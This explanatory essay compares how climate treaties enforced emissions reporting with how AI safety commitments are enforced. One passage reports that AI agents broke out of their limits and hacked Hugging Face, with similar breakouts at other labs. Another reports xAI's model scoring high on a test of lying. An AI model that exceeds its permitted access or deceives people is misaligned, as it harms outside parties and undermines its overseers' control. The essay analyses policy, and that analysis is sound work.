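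The visiting team found that the new compilers had received their predecessors' data. Ministry staff would work with the new contractor throughout its five-year contract, deputies would cover for people who left, and the ministry would keep its own archive of all inventory information. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records these details and calls the new inventory a considerable improvement.

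The suspension doesn't fully explain these repairs, because Greece was already rebuilding its system and had reported progress at the March hearing. But the procedure clearly added the requirement that Greece show reviewers a working system, not just promise to build one, before it could trade again.

### Ukraine leaves too much "not estimated"

Ukraine had a functioning inventory team and submitted its 2010 report on time. But reviewers found that it was not collecting enough data, had marked many sources "not estimated" and could not properly identify the land it had to account for. Earlier review teams had repeatedly asked for improvements, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2011).

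Ukraine blamed the economic crisis for delays in funding research and said it had prioritized other parts of the inventory. Its 2011 report had far fewer gaps, and four research projects were due to finish that year. Ukraine asked the enforcement branch to wait for the first results of a review visit planned for 10 to 15 October 2011. The branch refused and suspended Ukraine on 12 October.

That review concluded that Ukraine's system was performing its functions. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee, the branch still postponed its decision on reinstatement in February 2012 so that it could take expert advice first. Ukraine regained its trading rights on 9 March, almost five months after losing them.

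The notation keys made each gap visible, and a record of gaps and ignored recommendations gave the branch something definite to act on. But the review team finished its report almost 14 months after Ukraine submitted the inventory, and by then Ukraine had submitted the next one. Ukraine complained about the delay, but the branch said it had no mandate to judge how the review had been run.

Ukraine came before the branch again in 2016 because it had not submitted the final report needed to show whether it had met its first Kyoto target. The branch ruled against it on 7 September, according to UNFCCC (2020). The dispute ended only in 2017, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol II*. Ukraine took longer to fix the problem this time, possibly in part because it had less to gain from trading once the first Kyoto period was over.

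### Why a trading ban hurt

The Kyoto Protocol had no fines. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference to a country that exceeded its own.

Ukraine's limit was roughly its 1990 level of emissions. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) has the latest figures, which are 964 million tonnes in 1990 and 417 million in 2010, after the collapse of Soviet industry. That left more than 500 million tonnes a year to spare. According to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012), Ukraine had sold over 100 million tonnes since 2009, more than any other developed country. At an illustrative price of $10 a tonne, those sales would have brought in over $1 billion.

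According to Mondaq, Bulgaria lost its trading rights for seven months from June 2010, and Romania lost its rights in August 2011. Their 2010 emissions were 48 and 63 percent below base-year levels, respectively, so they too probably had a lot to sell.

The penalty also suited the fault, because a buyer needs to know that the seller has spare tonnes, and nobody can know that without a reliable inventory. It is less clear how much money Greece stood to lose. The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading* reported that the ruling was the first of its kind, so public embarrassment may have mattered as much as the money.

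### The Paris committee writes letters

The Paris Agreement has its own compliance committee, which must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can open a case without the country's consent when a mandatory report is missing, but it needs that consent when a report has "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the rules.

At its April 2025 meeting, three months after the first reports were due, the committee opened cases against 37 countries that had not submitted everything required. Thirty had no inventory. The committee asked each country what had gone wrong and when it would report, and offered to put it in touch with bodies that could help. It held consultations with four countries that autumn, by video because it had no money to meet in person. More than 45 countries with overdue reports or climate targets did not answer, according to the Paris Agreement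 Implementation and Compliance Committee (2025).

By October the number of countries with missing reports had fallen from 37 to 28, but the filing figures don't show whether the letters worked. Eleven countries had filed late in the three months before the committee opened any case, and nine filed in the six months afterwards. The later group probably faced harder problems, such as war or the lack of a working inventory system, which could explain the slower pace.

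The committee had made even less progress on reports that were submitted but broke the rules. The review backlog left it few final reports to examine, and in October 2025 it was still working out how to recognise a persistent inconsistency, with three meetings planned for 2026. A fault can hardly count as persistent until reviewers have seen it more than once, and second reports are only now falling due, so the committee's first serious test will probably come in 2027 or later. Even then, a country can refuse to have its faults discussed.

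### Leaving the system

#### Canada

Canada had promised under Kyoto to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By current figures, they were 20 percent above that level in 2010. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, so a country 100 million tonnes over its target would have to make up 130 million.

In December 2011 Canada announced it would leave the protocol. The environment minister said staying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first Kyoto period ended, so the committee never ruled on Canada's target.

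Canada left the protocol but stayed in the underlying climate convention. It still submits an inventory every year, most recently on 14 April 2026. Canada left because of the binding target, and evidently found reporting alone tolerable.

#### The United States

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol but submitted inventories under the convention for almost three decades. It missed the deadline for the first time on 15 April 2025, according to E&E News' *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions*. The gap is publicly visible as a blank row for the United States in UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2025* (2025).

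The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had compiled the inventory but not published it, which CBS News said was a first in nearly 30 years. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a non-profit organisation, requested the inventory under freedom of information law and put it online, so domestic law made it public when the treaty could not.

A report was missing again in 2026. The UN's list has 43 parties, made up of 42 developed countries and the European Union, and by 7 August only the United States had submitted nothing. On 15 April, the University of Maryland had published a substitute that used the EPA's methods (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). The EPA has never explained why it stopped publishing its own.

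The United States is still a member of the convention, so it was required to submit both reports. It faced no penalty because the convention has no equivalent of Kyoto's enforcement branch. A country that leaves the convention also leaves any agreement under it, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains.

The substitute inventory may become harder to produce. According to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), the agency moved the 2026 deadline for companies' emissions reports from March to October and has proposed permanently ending the reporting requirement for 46 kinds of source. The university can copy the government's method but can't compel companies such as refineries to supply the data.

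### AI reports that arrived late or did not match

In AI, missing reports have mostly been noticed by journalists and campaigners. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, describes several alleged breaches in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher). This is the accusers' account, but it includes the companies' replies. The table adds an earlier, widely reported case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

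| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Journalists, later British legislators | Midas Project | Midas Project |
| Evidence | No model report at launch | A score of 71.9 percent on a test of lying, when xAI's own limit was 50 | 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, with no new model report |
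| Company's reply | The release was experimental | The limit did not apply to a coding model | The older model's evaluations applied; later, that Google had run extra tests |
| What followed | A short report about three weeks after launch | No known penalty; a later model scored 49 percent | A new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own report a week later |

The Deep Think case is an outlier check done by hand. A score that more than doubles suggests an important change, and Google promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher infers from the timing that the update was already running on the unannounced Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is plausible but unproven, because an outsider cannot see which model answers a question.

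Anyone could compare xAI's score with its limit, because both were public. The dispute was over which models the limit covered. If the framework had named those models, it would have settled the question before release.

All three cases concerned voluntary promises. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google and other companies had made the promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Publicity probably sped up Google's report, but readers still lacked it during the model's first weeks of use, when it would have been most useful.

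### The first alleged breach of SB 53

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework binding. The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect.

In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cyberattack skills "High", the first time it had given a model that rating. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. In its report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to the Midas Project that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test that ability.

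Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both read the text and did not find it ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

As in Greece's case, the evidence was in documents that the accused had supplied. But a review team examined Greece's documents and a committee then decided what the rules meant. California has no similar body to decide what a framework means before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's defence is also awkward because, if a safeguard depends on an ability that the company cannot test, the company can never establish that the safeguard is required.

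### An incident the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their intended limits and hacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI disclosed this itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts days later.

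California's attorney general still announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance in the suit.

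These are allegations, and the case is only weeks old, but it shows that a government may still be able to act when a reporting law has a gap. Public nuisance is a very old legal idea, and courts can apply it to companies whose products legislators did not foresee. But such a case starts after the harm, and a missing or misleading model report matters most before anything has gone wrong.

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short for a full case history. By comparison, Greece was suspended a year and two days after it missed its deadline.

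### What a government and a company stand to lose

A government can legally leave a climate treaty by giving a year's notice. A company cannot opt out of the laws of a place where it does business, but it has other ways to limit their effect on it.

**A developer can promise less.** SB 53 holds a developer to a framework it writes itself. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with the law, while its fuller safety policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from that voluntary policy its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Greece could not have escaped suspension this way, because it had no power to rewrite the inventory guidelines alone. The policy analyst Dean Ball defends the flexible approach, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical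 standards. Even if he is right, it does not follow that each company should write its own standards.

**A developer can lobby.** The governor vetoed an earlier and broader California bill, SB 1047. SB 53 then lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, thinks the final law should have covered incidents like the Hugging Face hack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI now wants tougher rules (Fortune, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This may be sincere, but tougher rules would also bind its competitors, and a company facing an investigation has reason to look cooperative.

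A developer can limit its reporting duties by keeping a model in-house, where few apply, or by delaying its release in a strict jurisdiction. Moving its headquarters would help less, because the European rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. To escape those rules, the developer would also have to give up its European customers.

The size of the penalty affects all these choices. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026, that is about 26 minutes of revenue. The European maximum for developers of these models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for the same company. Suppose that running a proper evaluation would delay a release and cost $50 million. The Californian fine would not deter the company from skipping the evaluation even if it were certain to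 be caught. The European one would, if the chance of the full fine were above

50 ÷ 600 = 8 percent.

But heavy consequences can distort the evaluation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. A government near its Kyoto limit had a similar reason to prefer a low emissions figure. The Kyoto suspensions largely avoided this problem because they penalized poor inventory systems, regardless of the emissions reported. An AI law could likewise reserve its heaviest penalties for missing tests and false statements, so that reporting an alarming score never brings a heavier penalty than hiding it.

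### Faults that never became cases

None of these cases involves a proven false figure. Greece lost the staff who compiled its inventory, Ukraine left gaps in its reporting, and the AI companies published late or appeared to break written promises. Outsiders can find such faults by reading. A ministry that invented a plausible coal figure, or a developer that invented a plausible virology score, would not appear among these cases, so the cases don't show how common such falsehoods are.

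They are also too few to measure deterrence, so we can't tell how many countries, if any, improved their inventories because they had seen Greece suspended. Watchdogs also choose which companies to watch. The largest American developers publish the most and attract the most attention, so they will collect more accusations than a company that publishes nothing.

### Where AI enforcement could be stronger

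Kyoto reviewers could visit only with a government's consent, and the Paris committee cannot discuss a persistent fault without it. California did not need OpenAI's consent to serve its subpoena. A court can order a company to hand over test records and can question staff under oath, which might expose a false score that no document review would catch. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires the state to revisit the law every year, far more often than governments update the inventory guidelines.

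Europe also has something close to Kyoto's trading ban. Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. This could hurt a company that earns its money by selling access to models as much as losing the carbon market hurt Ukraine, and the company could not avoid the loss by leaving the European market. These measures would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.
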